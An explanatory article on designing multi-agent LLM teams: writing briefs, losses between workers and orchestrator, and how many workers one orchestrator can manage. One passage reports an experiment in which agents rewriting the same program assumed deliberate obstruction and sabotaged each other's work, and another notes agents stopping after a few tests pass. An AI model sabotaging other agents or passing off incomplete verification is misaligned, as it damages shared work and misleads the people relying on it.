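On an internal Anthropic research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with workers running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. In one task, the team named all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies. Anthropic reports only the relative gain, not the two scores, and the budgets weren't equal. It attributes the advantage of such teams mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in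 performance. The 90.2% gain therefore can't show how much the division of work or the better briefs contributed.

More recent results leave teams less room to improve on a single agent at search. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reports that one agent solved 83.73% of BrowseComp and a team solved 86.57%. The 90.2% gain from 2025 came from a different test and a weaker model, so these figures don't measure how far the advantage has fallen, but they do show that the earlier gain is a poor guide to what a team would add today.

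Communication during a run has also changed. In the 2025 system, the lead agent couldn't redirect its workers until the whole group had finished, so one slow worker could delay the whole run. In tests reported in the Claude Opus 5 system card (July 2026), Anthropic used workers that ran while the lead continued working. The lead could check on them, send new instructions or delete them, and the workers could message each other. Anthropic also tested groups of peers in which every agent had the same tools and saw the full task, with one agent as lead.

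Anthropic tried both arrangements on ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Five peers were 2.2 times as fast as a single agent at reaching an average score of 0.6, but used more tokens. Workers under a lead improved speed by less but reached the highest final score. The times are calculated from token counts and tool use, not measured directly. Even so, the results weaken Anthropic's judgement in 2025 that most coding was a poor fit for teams. Workers under a lead still saw only the lead's instructions, not the original task, so they need a good brief even with faster communication.

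### A poor brief and a good one

The orchestrator in the purchase example might give its legal worker this brief:

> You are an expert in company law. Review the legal position of the company we may buy and report anything important.

The worker doesn't know where the contracts are, what decision depends on them or what its colleagues are doing. It could spend the whole run on trademarks and lawsuits and still reasonably claim to have followed the brief. A better version would be:

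> A director is deciding whether to buy the company. Find out which of its contracts could end or become more expensive if the company is sold. Read all twelve contracts in the "Current contracts" folder, including their amendments. Don't search the web or estimate the company's value. The filings worker is collecting revenue by customer and the news worker is covering lawsuits, so leave both to them. Give each customer's full legal name so I can match your findings to the revenue figures. For every contract, list the end date and any clause on change of ownership, exclusivity or penalties, with the exact wording and page number. If two separate searches find no such clause, write "not found". Start with contracts that the other side can cancel. Add anything else that could change the director's decision. Use at most 30 tool calls, and stop once you have covered all twelve contracts. If a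 contract is missing or two versions conflict, finish the others and report the problem instead of guessing.

The goal includes the director's decision because the worker will meet clauses nobody anticipated and must judge whether they matter. The assignment also needs facts the orchestrator learned earlier. In Anthropic's sample brief for a security reviewer, the lead gives the location of the code, names three areas to check, explains how the program stores login tokens and asks for severity ratings. Without that explanation, the reviewer might have to work out the storage method itself. The sample has no effort limit and doesn't mention other workers, which may be fine for one reviewer but would be risky for several.

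Telling agents about each other can prevent conflict as well as duplicated work. In one experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Their goals were incompatible, so a better description of the team wouldn't have resolved the conflict by itself, but it would have given them a reason to ask for a decision before fighting over the program.

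The instructions on sources and form make the report easier to check. Human testers found that Anthropic's early research agents chose pages designed to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers, and advice on source quality helped to correct this. Akay and colleagues told their workers to answer every item with either "Found" and the evidence or "Not found in this document", after at least two searches. An orchestrator can then tell a contract without a cancellation clause from one the worker never searched properly. For work that changes something, the brief should name the check that shows the work is finished. Anthropic recommends asking the agent to run every test and list all failures, because an agent told to "make sure it works" may stop after one or two tests pass.

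An effort limit stops the worker from continuing after it has enough information, as Anthropic saw its early agents do. The limit has to fit the assignment. With 30 calls, the legal worker can open each contract and run at least one search in it, but with ten it would have to skip some contracts or guess.

If the orchestrator can send messages during a run, the worker can ask its question immediately. Otherwise, it should finish what it can and put the question in its report, as the brief above requires. A missing contract is a better reason to ask than a small choice of wording, since constant questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

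A longer brief isn't necessarily better. Akay and colleagues instruct their coordinator to specify what to extract but leave the method to the worker. They suspect that incomplete lists of facts contributed to the team's lower score on technical papers. This suggests that a brief should include a full list of questions but little instruction on how to search. None of these sources tests the elements of a brief separately, so the list of elements is based mainly on developers' experience with failures.

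### Eighty agents building a game

Assigning roles is harder when agents change a shared product. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code store. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed teams for jobs such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The last prompt made one agent CEO and required the others to take assignments from it.

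The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a speed unsuited to human players. The result is weak evidence against hierarchy in general, because the experiment changed only what the prompts said. Anthropic describes the CEO as having no special tools or control over the code store, so other agents could ignore its assignments and keep working. The published charts also average the three prompts together, so readers can't check whether the CEO affected coordination without improving the game.

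Anthropic found much larger differences between models, using two measures. One is the merge fraction, the share of its pull requests that a group merges by the end. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that takes effect when someone merges it into the main version of the program.

The other measure, code sharing, describes how much an agent works in files that others also wrote. If agent $a$ wrote a proportion $w_{af}$ of file $f$, its score is

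$$S_a = \frac{\sum_f w_{af}(1-w_{af})}{\sum_f w_{af}}$$

The term $1-w_{af}$ is the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, and the average gives more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share. An agent that wrote every line of all its files scores 0, and one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores only about 0.08, because the file it wrote alone has most of the weight. The published figure for each group is the median of its agents' scores.

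Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, did worst at merging. In groups of 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. The fraction they merged also fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the median agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest, had both a high merge fraction and relatively high code sharing.

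### Why owning files is not the same as collaborating

Sole ownership is still sensible. Anthropic warns that two members of an agent team can overwrite each other's work if they edit the same file, and recommends giving each member different files. For subagents, it suggests separate working copies of the project as an alternative. These prevent overwriting while the agents work, but the conflict may return when someone combines the copies. The agents in the game experiment had separate machines, but the older models still produced hundreds of changes that nobody merged.

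A high merge fraction shows that changes went into the program, but those changes may not work together. Suppose two agents are extending the manufacturer's payroll program. One owns the file that records working time, and the other owns the file that calculates pay. The first agent starts storing working time in minutes instead of hours. Its change merges without a conflict because nobody else has edited that file, and the program then pays everyone 60 times too much.

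Collaborating agents would have agreed on the unit beforehand, or read each other's code and adjusted their own. Agents can sometimes do this without editing the same file, which gives them a low sharing score, while two agents that keep overwriting parts of each other's work can get a high score because the file ends up with mixed authorship. The score therefore can't prove whether agents collaborated. The game experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the newer models found different ways to avoid conflicts, and that most of them did it by staying apart.

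An orchestrator that assigns files should therefore also assign the connections between them. For the payroll program, both briefs should specify the unit of time, the format of each record and who may change them. If the agent responsible for pay needs a different format, it should ask the orchestrator, which can update both briefs before either agent continues. One agent should then run the whole program on a few employees whose correct pay is known, because tests of either file alone could miss the error.

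## What is lost between workers and orchestrator

Even with a good brief, a worker returns only a small part of what it has read. In the purchase example, the filings worker might read 80,000 tokens and write a 1,000-token report. The orchestrator works from that report, so nothing the worker left out can affect the recommendation unless the orchestrator opens the documents itself.

### Choosing what matters too early

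A report leaves out details that nobody can recover from it. This is usually harmless, since a director doesn't need most of what is in thirty filings. Problems arise because each worker chooses what to keep before it knows what the others have found.

Many healthy companies depend on a large customer, so the filings worker could reasonably drop its line about the 35% customer to make room for debts and profit margins. The legal worker could also reasonably leave out the cancellation clause, because it has no information about how much that customer buys. The orchestrator would then be unable to connect the two facts.

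A worker can greatly underrate such a fact. Suppose that half of all comparable companies have a customer this large, that in half of them the largest customer can cancel, that the two are unrelated, and that buying is a mistake only when both are true. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The director starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether buying is a mistake. Learning either fact alone removes 0.31 bits on average, but learning both removes all 0.81. If the legal worker has already reported the cancellation clause, learning the customer's share of revenue removes a full bit of uncertainty, about three times what the filings worker would estimate from its own documents.

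The risk also grows with the number of facts the orchestrator has to combine. If each worker has an 80% chance of reporting its fact, two facts both reach the orchestrator 64% of the time, and three all reach it about half the time.

Facts can also disappear after a worker has found them. Tran and Kiela examined such cases in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using a team in which workers took turns and a final agent combined their outputs. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost the right answer in the same way in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right. With so few cases, the difference between 19% and 13% is too small to show that passing messages caused the loss.

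### What the data processing inequality proves

A theorem from information theory sets a limit on what any team can recover from reports. Let $X$ be the right answer to the director's question, $Y$ everything the workers read, and $Z$ their reports. If the workers compute $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. The data processing inequality means that the reports the orchestrator receives can't contain more information about the right answer than the documents do.

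Tran and Kiela use it to argue that the best possible single agent with all the documents does at least as well as the best possible orchestrator that reads only the workers' reports. The single agent could write the same reports for itself and decide exactly as the orchestrator would, so it could always match the orchestrator's error rate. It might also find a better way to use the documents.

The size of the loss follows from the same assumption:

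$$I(X;Y) - I(X;Z) = I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The right-hand side is how much someone who had read every report could still learn from the documents. It is zero when the reports contain everything relevant to the question. If the director only wants to know when a contract ends, a report giving just that date loses nothing. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), Ao and colleagues proved a similar result for teams of agents. When a team is scored on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, the expected loss in score from communicating through messages equals this kind of quantity.

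The theorem compares ideal readers, so it doesn't show that one agent will beat a team in practice. An ideal reader uses a clause on page 3 of the first filing just as well after reading another 200,000 tokens, but real models don't. The theorem also compares only readers of the same material. *PACE* (2026) reports that the limit holds in experiments when the budget of reasoning tokens is fixed and the single agent's reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows. It adds that teams can get round the limit when a task requires separate contexts or tools that run in parallel.

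In the purchase example, four workers reading 80,000 tokens each would read 320,000 in total. A single agent with a 200,000-token window couldn't hold all of that, so it would have to summarise its own history. Those summaries would also lose information, and the same inequality applies to them. The practical comparison is therefore between two ways of losing information. The single agent has one advantage, because it already knows what it kept from the filings when it reads the contracts.

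### When a short note works better than the full history

Anchan and Sen measured both kinds of loss on one task. An agent had to keep the running balance of an account through a long list of transactions. Some transactions reversed an earlier one or released money it had held, but identified it only by reference number, so the agent needed the amount from up to twelve steps back. In one version, a single agent handled the whole list in one growing conversation. In the other, a new agent took over after every five transactions and started from the previous agent's note.

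The single agent got worse as its history grew. It failed on 2.7% of transactions when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. The agents that started from notes avoided most of this decline. With 20 transactions, the chain of agents ended with the right balance 64% of the time, compared with 49% for the single agent. With 100 transactions, the chain was right 10% of the time and the single agent 0%. The two systems had the same token limit for each transaction, but the chain wrote about twice as many tokens on the shorter lists because of the notes.

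To isolate the loss caused by the note, Anchan and Sen ran the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once from a note, and corrected for the difference in length. Notes averaging 137, 183 and 255 tokens lowered the chance of completing the five transactions by roughly 7%, 4% and 1%. The uncertainty is too large for the experiment to show that the notes caused any loss. For the middle length, the 95% interval runs from an 11% improvement to a 16% loss.

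Reports in general may lose more than these notes did. The researchers told each agent what to put in its note: the balance, every open hold, and the reference number and amount of the last twelve transactions. They could do this because they had designed the task and knew what the next agent might need. In the purchase example, nobody knows beforehand that the filings worker's 35% will matter to a clause in the contracts. The test also used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and passed notes along a chain, where each agent had a single source and a single reader.

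Tran and Kiela instead damaged the input to Qwen3-30B in four ways and compared one agent with a sequential team at the same budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed level or ahead. A team seems to help most when the text is misleading, and extra length alone isn't enough. Contracts with conflicting amendments may therefore justify separate workers better than a large number of clear contracts would.

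### Questions that need several exchanges

Some questions can't be answered from one round of short reports, however carefully the workers write them. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) proved how much agents must communicate to answer three kinds of question when each agent holds a separate part of the facts.

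| Kind of question | In the purchase example | Communication needed | Can more workers save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | What is the penalty for a late delivery? | The same for any number of workers | No |
| Follow something through many changes | Is a licence still valid after years of suspensions and renewals? | Grows with the number of workers | Yes |
| Follow a chain of $k$ facts | Can the owner of the largest customer end its own supply contract? | Grows with $k$ | Not in the worst case |

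The chain in the last row has three links. The filings show who the largest customer is, the news shows which group owns it, and the contracts show whether that group can cancel. No worker can look up its fact until it has the previous one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that when the facts are spread across different agents, the number of messages needed in the worst case is proportional to $k$, even with the best protocol. If one agent happens to hold several links, the team needs fewer messages.

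The proof assumes that agents are simplified transformers (the type of network behind language models) in which each attention unit attends to only one position in the text. It also assumes that all agents see the full question, that they hold equal, non-overlapping parts of the facts, and that each message is a single token. The researchers say the results also hold for longer messages if their length has a fixed limit.

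That last condition matters to a designer because a long report can replace several exchanges. If the legal worker reports the cancellation terms of all twelve contracts, as the better brief in the previous section asked, it doesn't need to know who the largest customer is. With twelve thousand contracts, that report would be too long to be useful, and the orchestrator would have to find out the customer's name first and then ask the worker about that customer's contract.

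Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a protocol of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B. A manager asked for one link, received the answer and sent out the next question. This generally worked better than running several agents on the whole question and taking the most common answer, and its advantage grew with the number of links. With four links, the shortest chains in the test, voting sometimes won. The researchers suggest that the added chance of failure in each extra round outweighed the benefit of searching less text. Decomposition was also more useful on longer tasks in the ledger results, but neither test shows how long a task must be before decomposition becomes the better choice for a current model.

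### Facts that only one agent holds

Psychologists have long studied a version of the purchase problem in human groups. In a "hidden profile" task, every member knows some facts that favour the wrong choice, and each also knows one that the others don't. The group can find the right choice only if members mention what they alone know, but people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

Anthropic gave tasks like this to groups of four agents in August 2026. The agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the scenarios themselves were easy.

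Most of the groups did worse than chance, since a coin toss between two options would be right half the time. The scoring may explain some of this, because a two-two split isn't a majority for the right option. But the shared facts also pointed to the wrong answer, and a group that discussed only those facts would reach it confidently. According to Anthropic, this can happen because an agent never mentions its own fact, or because it mentions the fact but gives way once the others agree.

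*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found the same gap with older models from several companies. Over 65 tasks and 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. In one task, a town must choose where to evacuate its people. Every agent knows that the hotels in West City have supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that a dam is about to release water into the river, which is already almost level with the bridge to West City.

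Li and colleagues then looked for where the groups failed. On 18 of the tasks, they made every agent disclose all its facts in its opening message. Success rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in sharing them. An added agent that summarised the discussion after each round couldn't recover facts that nobody had mentioned, and it helped much less, raising GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.3%.

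The two studies differ on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic reports that performance improves with model intelligence. Li and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's performance in groups and either its size or its performance alone, and the versions of GPT-5 they tested did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Anthropic tested newer models, but only its own, and one scored far above several weak ones, which is little evidence of a steady trend. Someone choosing a model for a team should test it on tasks that divide the facts among agents, because a high score alone may not carry over to group work.

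The agents in these groups were peers. Workers in a star layout don't see each other's opinions or vote, so they can't give way to a majority. If all the deciding facts reach the orchestrator, it is in much the same position as the single agent that was nearly always right. That makes a star look safer, and the results from forced disclosure support this.

But a worker in a star can still leave out its fact, and it has less chance to correct the mistake. In a discussion, the legal worker might mention cancellation rights and prompt the filings worker to bring up the 35%, but in a star the filings worker has already sent its report. Forced disclosure wouldn't solve this either, because the filings worker has 80,000 tokens, while Li and colleagues' agents each held about eight short facts. The orchestrator may also give too much weight to a view that three reports share, especially if all three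 workers started from the same optimistic brief. Neither study tested a star on these tasks, so their success rates don't predict how often the manufacturer's team would go wrong.

### Stale copies

Information can also be lost when a document changes while the team is working. Suppose the seller corrects its accounts during the run, lowering the largest customer's share of revenue from 35% to 20%. A worker that read the old accounts will keep using 35% unless someone tells it about the change.

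One solution is to send the current document to every agent at every step. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, calculates the cost. With $n$ agents, $S$ steps and a document of $|D|$ tokens, the team processes

$$n \times S \times |D|$$

tokens of that document alone. Five agents taking 50 steps with a plan of 8,192 tokens use 2,048,000 tokens, most of them for text that hasn't changed. Parakhin reports that this is the default in every orchestration framework he examined.

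Computer processors keep shared data consistent without sending every new value to every core. Each core keeps its own copy of data from main memory. When one core changes a value, the others receive only a notice that their copies are out of date, and they fetch the new value when they next need it. Parakhin applies this method to agents. A coordinating program records which version each agent has and allows only one agent to change a document at a time. It also limits how many steps an agent may take with an old copy.

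Under this method, each agent loads the document once and at most once more after each change. With $W$ changes, the cost is therefore no more than

$$n \times (1 + W) \times |D|$$

If the plan in the example changes five times, this comes to at most 245,760 tokens, or 12% of the tokens needed to resend it at every step. The saving shrinks as changes become more frequent, and disappears if the document changes at nearly every step and every agent reads each version.

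In Parakhin's simulations, the method saved 95% of the tokens when the number of changes was 5% of the number of steps, and 84% when it was 50%. In the second case, the formula above guarantees a saving of only about half, but the simulated agents did better because they often skipped several versions before reading the document again. The result therefore depends on how often Parakhin assumed agents would read. No language model took part, so the simulations don't show whether real agents would fetch a new version when they needed one, or whether their answers would be as good. The saving would be smaller for the many systems that already let agents open files on demand.

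A processor core overwrites the old value when it fetches a new one, but when an agent opens the corrected accounts, the old accounts stay in its history unless the program removes them, and the agent may quote the wrong figure. An old report in the orchestrator's history is just as misleading. Each report should therefore list the version of every document it relies on, so that the orchestrator can tell which findings to check after a change. This adds a few tokens to each report and needs no special protocol.

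### Comparing the remedies

A designer can reduce these losses by changing what workers return and by letting the orchestrator ask for more.

| Remedy | What it can save | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed report fields | Facts that the designer knew would matter | Unexpected findings have no place |
| Pointers to files and pages | Details that turn out to matter later | The orchestrator must know when to look, and then read the text |
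| Follow-up questions | Chains of facts held by different workers | Another round for each link |
| A required field for what doesn't fit the brief | Findings that nobody expected | Longer reports, some with filler |

The legal worker's report could combine most of them:

> I read all 12 contracts in the folder as it stood on 3 June. The Northway Foods contract can be cancelled on 30 days' notice if the company is sold (clause 9.2, page 14). I searched each of the other eleven twice and found no such right. I also found no price increases or penalties after a sale. Although it is outside the brief, the Northway contract requires the company to keep its older plant open until 2029, which matters if the buyer plans to close it. I left out payment terms, insurance and delivery schedules. Page references are in the file "legal notes".

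Fixed fields work best when the designer knows what the reader will need. In the ledger test, the notes had a required place for the balance, and the agents carried it over correctly in at least 99 of 100 handovers at every length. But workers may stop following the format after reading a lot of text. In another test, Anchan and Sen put an instruction about the form of the answer at the top of the context and added up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text before the question. With no added text, every response followed the instruction. With 63,000 tokens added, 25.5% didn't, although 47 of those 51 responses still gave the correct number. A program that reads the reports would have rejected all 51. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, but they didn't test this. It would be easy to try with a worker that reads 80,000 tokens, because the repeated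 instruction would add very little text.

A longer report loses less but gives the orchestrator more to read. In Anchan and Sen's model, the best length $s$ is the point where

$$-h'(s) = \lambda$$

Here $h(s)$ is the loss caused by a note of length $s$, and $\lambda$ is the harm that each extra token does to the reader's performance. The writer should keep adding material until the next token would do as much harm as good. The ledger test didn't find this point, because it included only three lengths and the longest did best. An orchestrator with ten workers has to read ten reports, which favours shorter ones.

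Pointers avoid part of this trade-off because a file name and page number take up only a few tokens and the full text stays available. But a pointer doesn't help if the orchestrator has no reason to follow it. The orchestrator might connect "Sales by customer, page 212" with the cancellation clause, but "See the filings, page 212" gives it no reason to. Parakhin describes systems that pass references instead of full documents, but his simulations measure only tokens. The orchestrator's answers could get worse if it rarely opens the files.

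Of these remedies, only follow-up questions let a worker choose again what to report after the other workers have reported. They are also expensive. A worker with 80,000 tokens in its history must reprocess all of them to answer one short question, though model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. If the worker has already shut down, a new one must reopen the documents. The orchestrator should save these questions for findings that could change the decision, and ask several at once when they don't depend on each other.

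One follow-up message to all the workers may be enough for the purchase. The orchestrator could send each worker a list of the others' main findings, one line each, and ask whether anything it left out now matters. If the filings worker saw "the largest customer can cancel if the company is sold", it would have a reason to mention the 35%. None of these experiments tests this step in a star, but it addresses the problem that workers choose what to include in their first reports without knowing what the others found.

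The best evidence for an "outside the brief" field in a worker's report comes from another test by Li and colleagues. They had each agent share one or two important facts and give one reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts, then voted. On the same 18 tasks, success rose from 3.7% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test changed several things at once and the agents were peers, so it doesn't show how much that one field would add.

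The field should call for a fact rather than an objection, because telling an agent to disagree can backfire. When Li and colleagues gave one agent in each group an adversarial role, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 89% to 31%. A better wording would be "Name anything you found that could change the decision but that the brief didn't cover, or write 'nothing'." Allowing "nothing" should reduce filler, although it also makes it easy for a worker to skip the question. None of these fields protects the orchestrator from a false report.

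A designer can measure the remaining loss by adapting Anchan and Sen's paired test. The manufacturer could take past purchases with known outcomes and run the orchestrator's final decision twice, once with the workers' reports and once with the original pages that turned out to matter. If the orchestrator does much better with the original pages, the reports are leaving out too much. If it does badly with both, longer reports won't help, and the manufacturer should look at the orchestrator or its instructions.

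## How many workers one orchestrator can handle

Each extra worker adds to the reports the orchestrator receives. The orchestrator needs room in its context window to read them and time to answer them, and either can run out first. A designer can estimate both limits from a short trial with a few workers.

### The limit on time

Suppose a worker runs for 240 seconds, sends a report and waits for its next brief. The orchestrator takes 20 seconds to read the report and write that brief. While one worker runs, the orchestrator has time to answer twelve others, so the largest team it can keep busy is

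$$\frac{240+20}{20} = 13$$

A fourteenth worker would add nothing because thirteen already send 180 reports an hour, the most the orchestrator can answer at 20 seconds each.

The formula comes from research on how many robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot stays effective after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort, $IE$, is roughly the time needed to instruct it. Inverting the fraction gives the share of the operator's attention one robot takes up, 20/260 or 7.7% in the example.

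These shares are useful when workers differ. In the purchase example, suppose the filings worker runs for 600 seconds and needs 30 seconds of attention, the legal worker 300 and 30, the operations worker 240 and 20, and the news worker 60 and 20. Their shares are 4.8%, 9.1%, 7.7% and 25%, or 47% in total. Two more news workers would bring the total to 97%, so a team of only six workers would take up almost all of the orchestrator's time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance in a similar way to find the largest number of robots one person can manage and which teams are feasible.

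*Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, instead divides a robot's activity time by the interaction time. For a worker that is idle until its next brief arrives, this gives 240/20, or 12. The two answers agree because a full team of 13 has 12 workers running at any moment and one waiting for its brief.

The time a worker can run alone is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured how long robots kept going when nobody touched them, but the results didn't match what happened in actual use. Operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave shorter tasks to robots they didn't trust. Olsen and Wood got better predictions from the actual time between instructions. Similarly, a worker might be able to search for an hour, but if it has misread its brief, the orchestrator needs to find out within minutes. The 240 seconds should therefore be measured in runs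 where the orchestrator checked its workers as often as the task required.

A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can raise a robot's neglect time by slowing it down. If the workers took 480 seconds to do the same work, the orchestrator could manage 25 of them, but it would still get 180 reports an hour.

### What happens when reports arrive unevenly

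The figure of 13 assumes that reports arrive at regular intervals. In practice, three workers may finish together and then none for a minute, so some reports wait while at other times the orchestrator has nothing to do. Later fan-out models add this waiting time. Queueing theory gives a simple estimate if both the running times and the answering times vary randomly around their averages, following an exponential distribution. With $n$ workers, the orchestrator is idle for a proportion of time

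$$P_0 = \left[\sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}\left(\frac{20}{240}\right)^k\right]^{-1}$$

and the average report waits for $\frac{20n}{1-P_0} - 260$ seconds before the orchestrator starts on it.

| Workers | Wait with regular reports | Wait with random timing | Orchestrator busy, random timing | Reports answered per hour, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 s | 10 s | 44% | 80 |
| 10 | 0 s | 27 s | 70% | 126 |
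| 13 | 0 s | 48 s | 85% | 152 |
| 20 | 140 s | 144 s | 99% | 178 |

Increasing the number of workers by 54%, from 13 to 20, produces only 17% more reports. Real timings probably vary less than assumed here, so actual waiting should fall between the two columns for waiting. About three-quarters of the calculated limit, or ten workers here, is a reasonable place to start.

The answering time may also grow with the team. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots. Suppose each worker adds one second to every answer. The limit is then the solution of

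$$n = \frac{240 + 20 + n}{20 + n}$$

which is about 9 instead of 13. An orchestrator doesn't have to recall a worker's situation from memory, since the earlier reports are in its context window, but it still has to find the relevant ones among many others.

Unlike a person, an orchestrator can read several reports in a single step. If it answers three waiting reports in 30 seconds instead of 60, each takes 10 seconds and the limit rises to 25 workers. The gain is smaller if writing briefs takes most of the time, because every worker still needs its own brief. Even for robots, the formula is only approximate. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new model is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

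None of this applies if the orchestrator has to wait for all its workers to finish, as the lead agent did in Anthropic's 2025 research system. Thirteen workers would then finish after about 240 seconds, and answering them one at a time would take another 260. Each round would last 500 seconds, compared with 260 if the workers reported at different times.

### The limit on reading

The reading limit depends on the number of reports and their length. Twenty workers that each send ten reports of 1,500 tokens give the orchestrator

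$$20 \times 10 \times 1{,}500 = 300{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

That doesn't fit in a 200,000-token context window. A larger window would hold it, but a model also tends to get worse at scheduling work as its context fills.

The total number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of reports, because the model processes its history again at each step. If the orchestrator takes one step per report, it processes 1,500 tokens after the first report, 3,000 after the second, and 300,000 after the 200th. Over 200 reports this adds up to about 30 million tokens, before any discount for recently processed text.

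The simplest remedy is to make workers report less often. Three reports per worker instead of ten would cut the total to 90,000 tokens and give the orchestrator fewer reports to answer, but it would notice mistakes later. Shortening each report to 500 tokens instead would cut the total to 100,000, but the workers would have to leave out more of what they found.

### Adding sub-leads

If twenty workers each need to send ten full reports, the designer can add sub-leads, agents that each orchestrate a few workers and report to the top orchestrator. With four sub-leads, each reads the reports of five workers, and the top orchestrator reads only the sub-leads' reports. The table assumes that these reports are as long and as frequent as the workers'.

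| | One orchestrator | Four sub-leads |
|---|---|---|
| Top orchestrator reads | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Each sub-lead reads | – | 75,000 |
| All of them together read | 300,000 | 360,000 |
| Tokens processed, counting repeats | 30 million | 9 million |

The team reads 20% more new text but processes much less in total, because no agent keeps all the reports in its history. The time limit is also less restrictive, since a sub-lead with five workers is busy only 38% of the time, using the figures from the first example.

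The top orchestrator and sub-leads share the reading most evenly when the number of sub-leads is near the square root of the number of workers. For 100 workers, that means ten sub-leads with ten workers each. The top orchestrator and the sub-leads would each read 150,000 tokens, whereas a single orchestrator would read 1.5 million.

Sub-leads add a second round of summarizing, which can lose more facts. The previous section used an 80% chance that a worker reports a given fact, so two facts both reached the orchestrator 64% of the time. If each sub-lead also has an 80% chance of passing a fact on, and the two facts go through different sub-leads, both arrive only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

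The designer can recover some of this loss by grouping the workers well. If the filings worker and the legal worker share a sub-lead, that sub-lead can connect the 35% customer with the right to cancel and report the conclusion. With the same 80% chance at each step, the conclusion arrives 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). The real figure may be higher, because an agent is much less likely to leave out "the company could lose a third of its revenue if we buy it" than either fact alone. Workers whose findings may affect each other should have the same sub-lead, even if this makes the groups uneven.

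Sub-leads also make mistakes more damaging, because if one misreads its brief, five workers do the wrong job until the top orchestrator notices. For a team of four to ten workers, shorter or less frequent reports are usually a better first step than adding sub-leads.

### The claimed ceiling of three or four agents

Kim and colleagues reached a much lower number. Besides comparing success rates, they counted how many turns of reasoning each layout needed and fitted a curve to the averages:

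$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns and $n$ the number of agents. Because the exponent is greater than 1, doubling the team more than doubles the turns. The equation gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers conclude that, with a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each agent too little for reasoning, and they call this a "hard resource ceiling".

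The curve is weak evidence about team size, because the five layouts behind it had only three sizes: one agent, three agents, and an orchestrator with three workers. With three agents, independent workers took 11.4 turns and a discussion took 26.1, so layout had a large effect of its own, which the curve mixes with the effect of adding agents. The curve also fits poorly. Kim and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.974, but their five published averages give only about 0.66 if the orchestrator counts as an agent.

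The design of a star suggests that turns grow more slowly than the fitted curve predicts. As the first section explained, a star's model calls rise in proportion to the number of workers if the number of rounds stays the same. Three workers took 27.7 turns, so twenty should take about 185, but the fitted curve gives 539.

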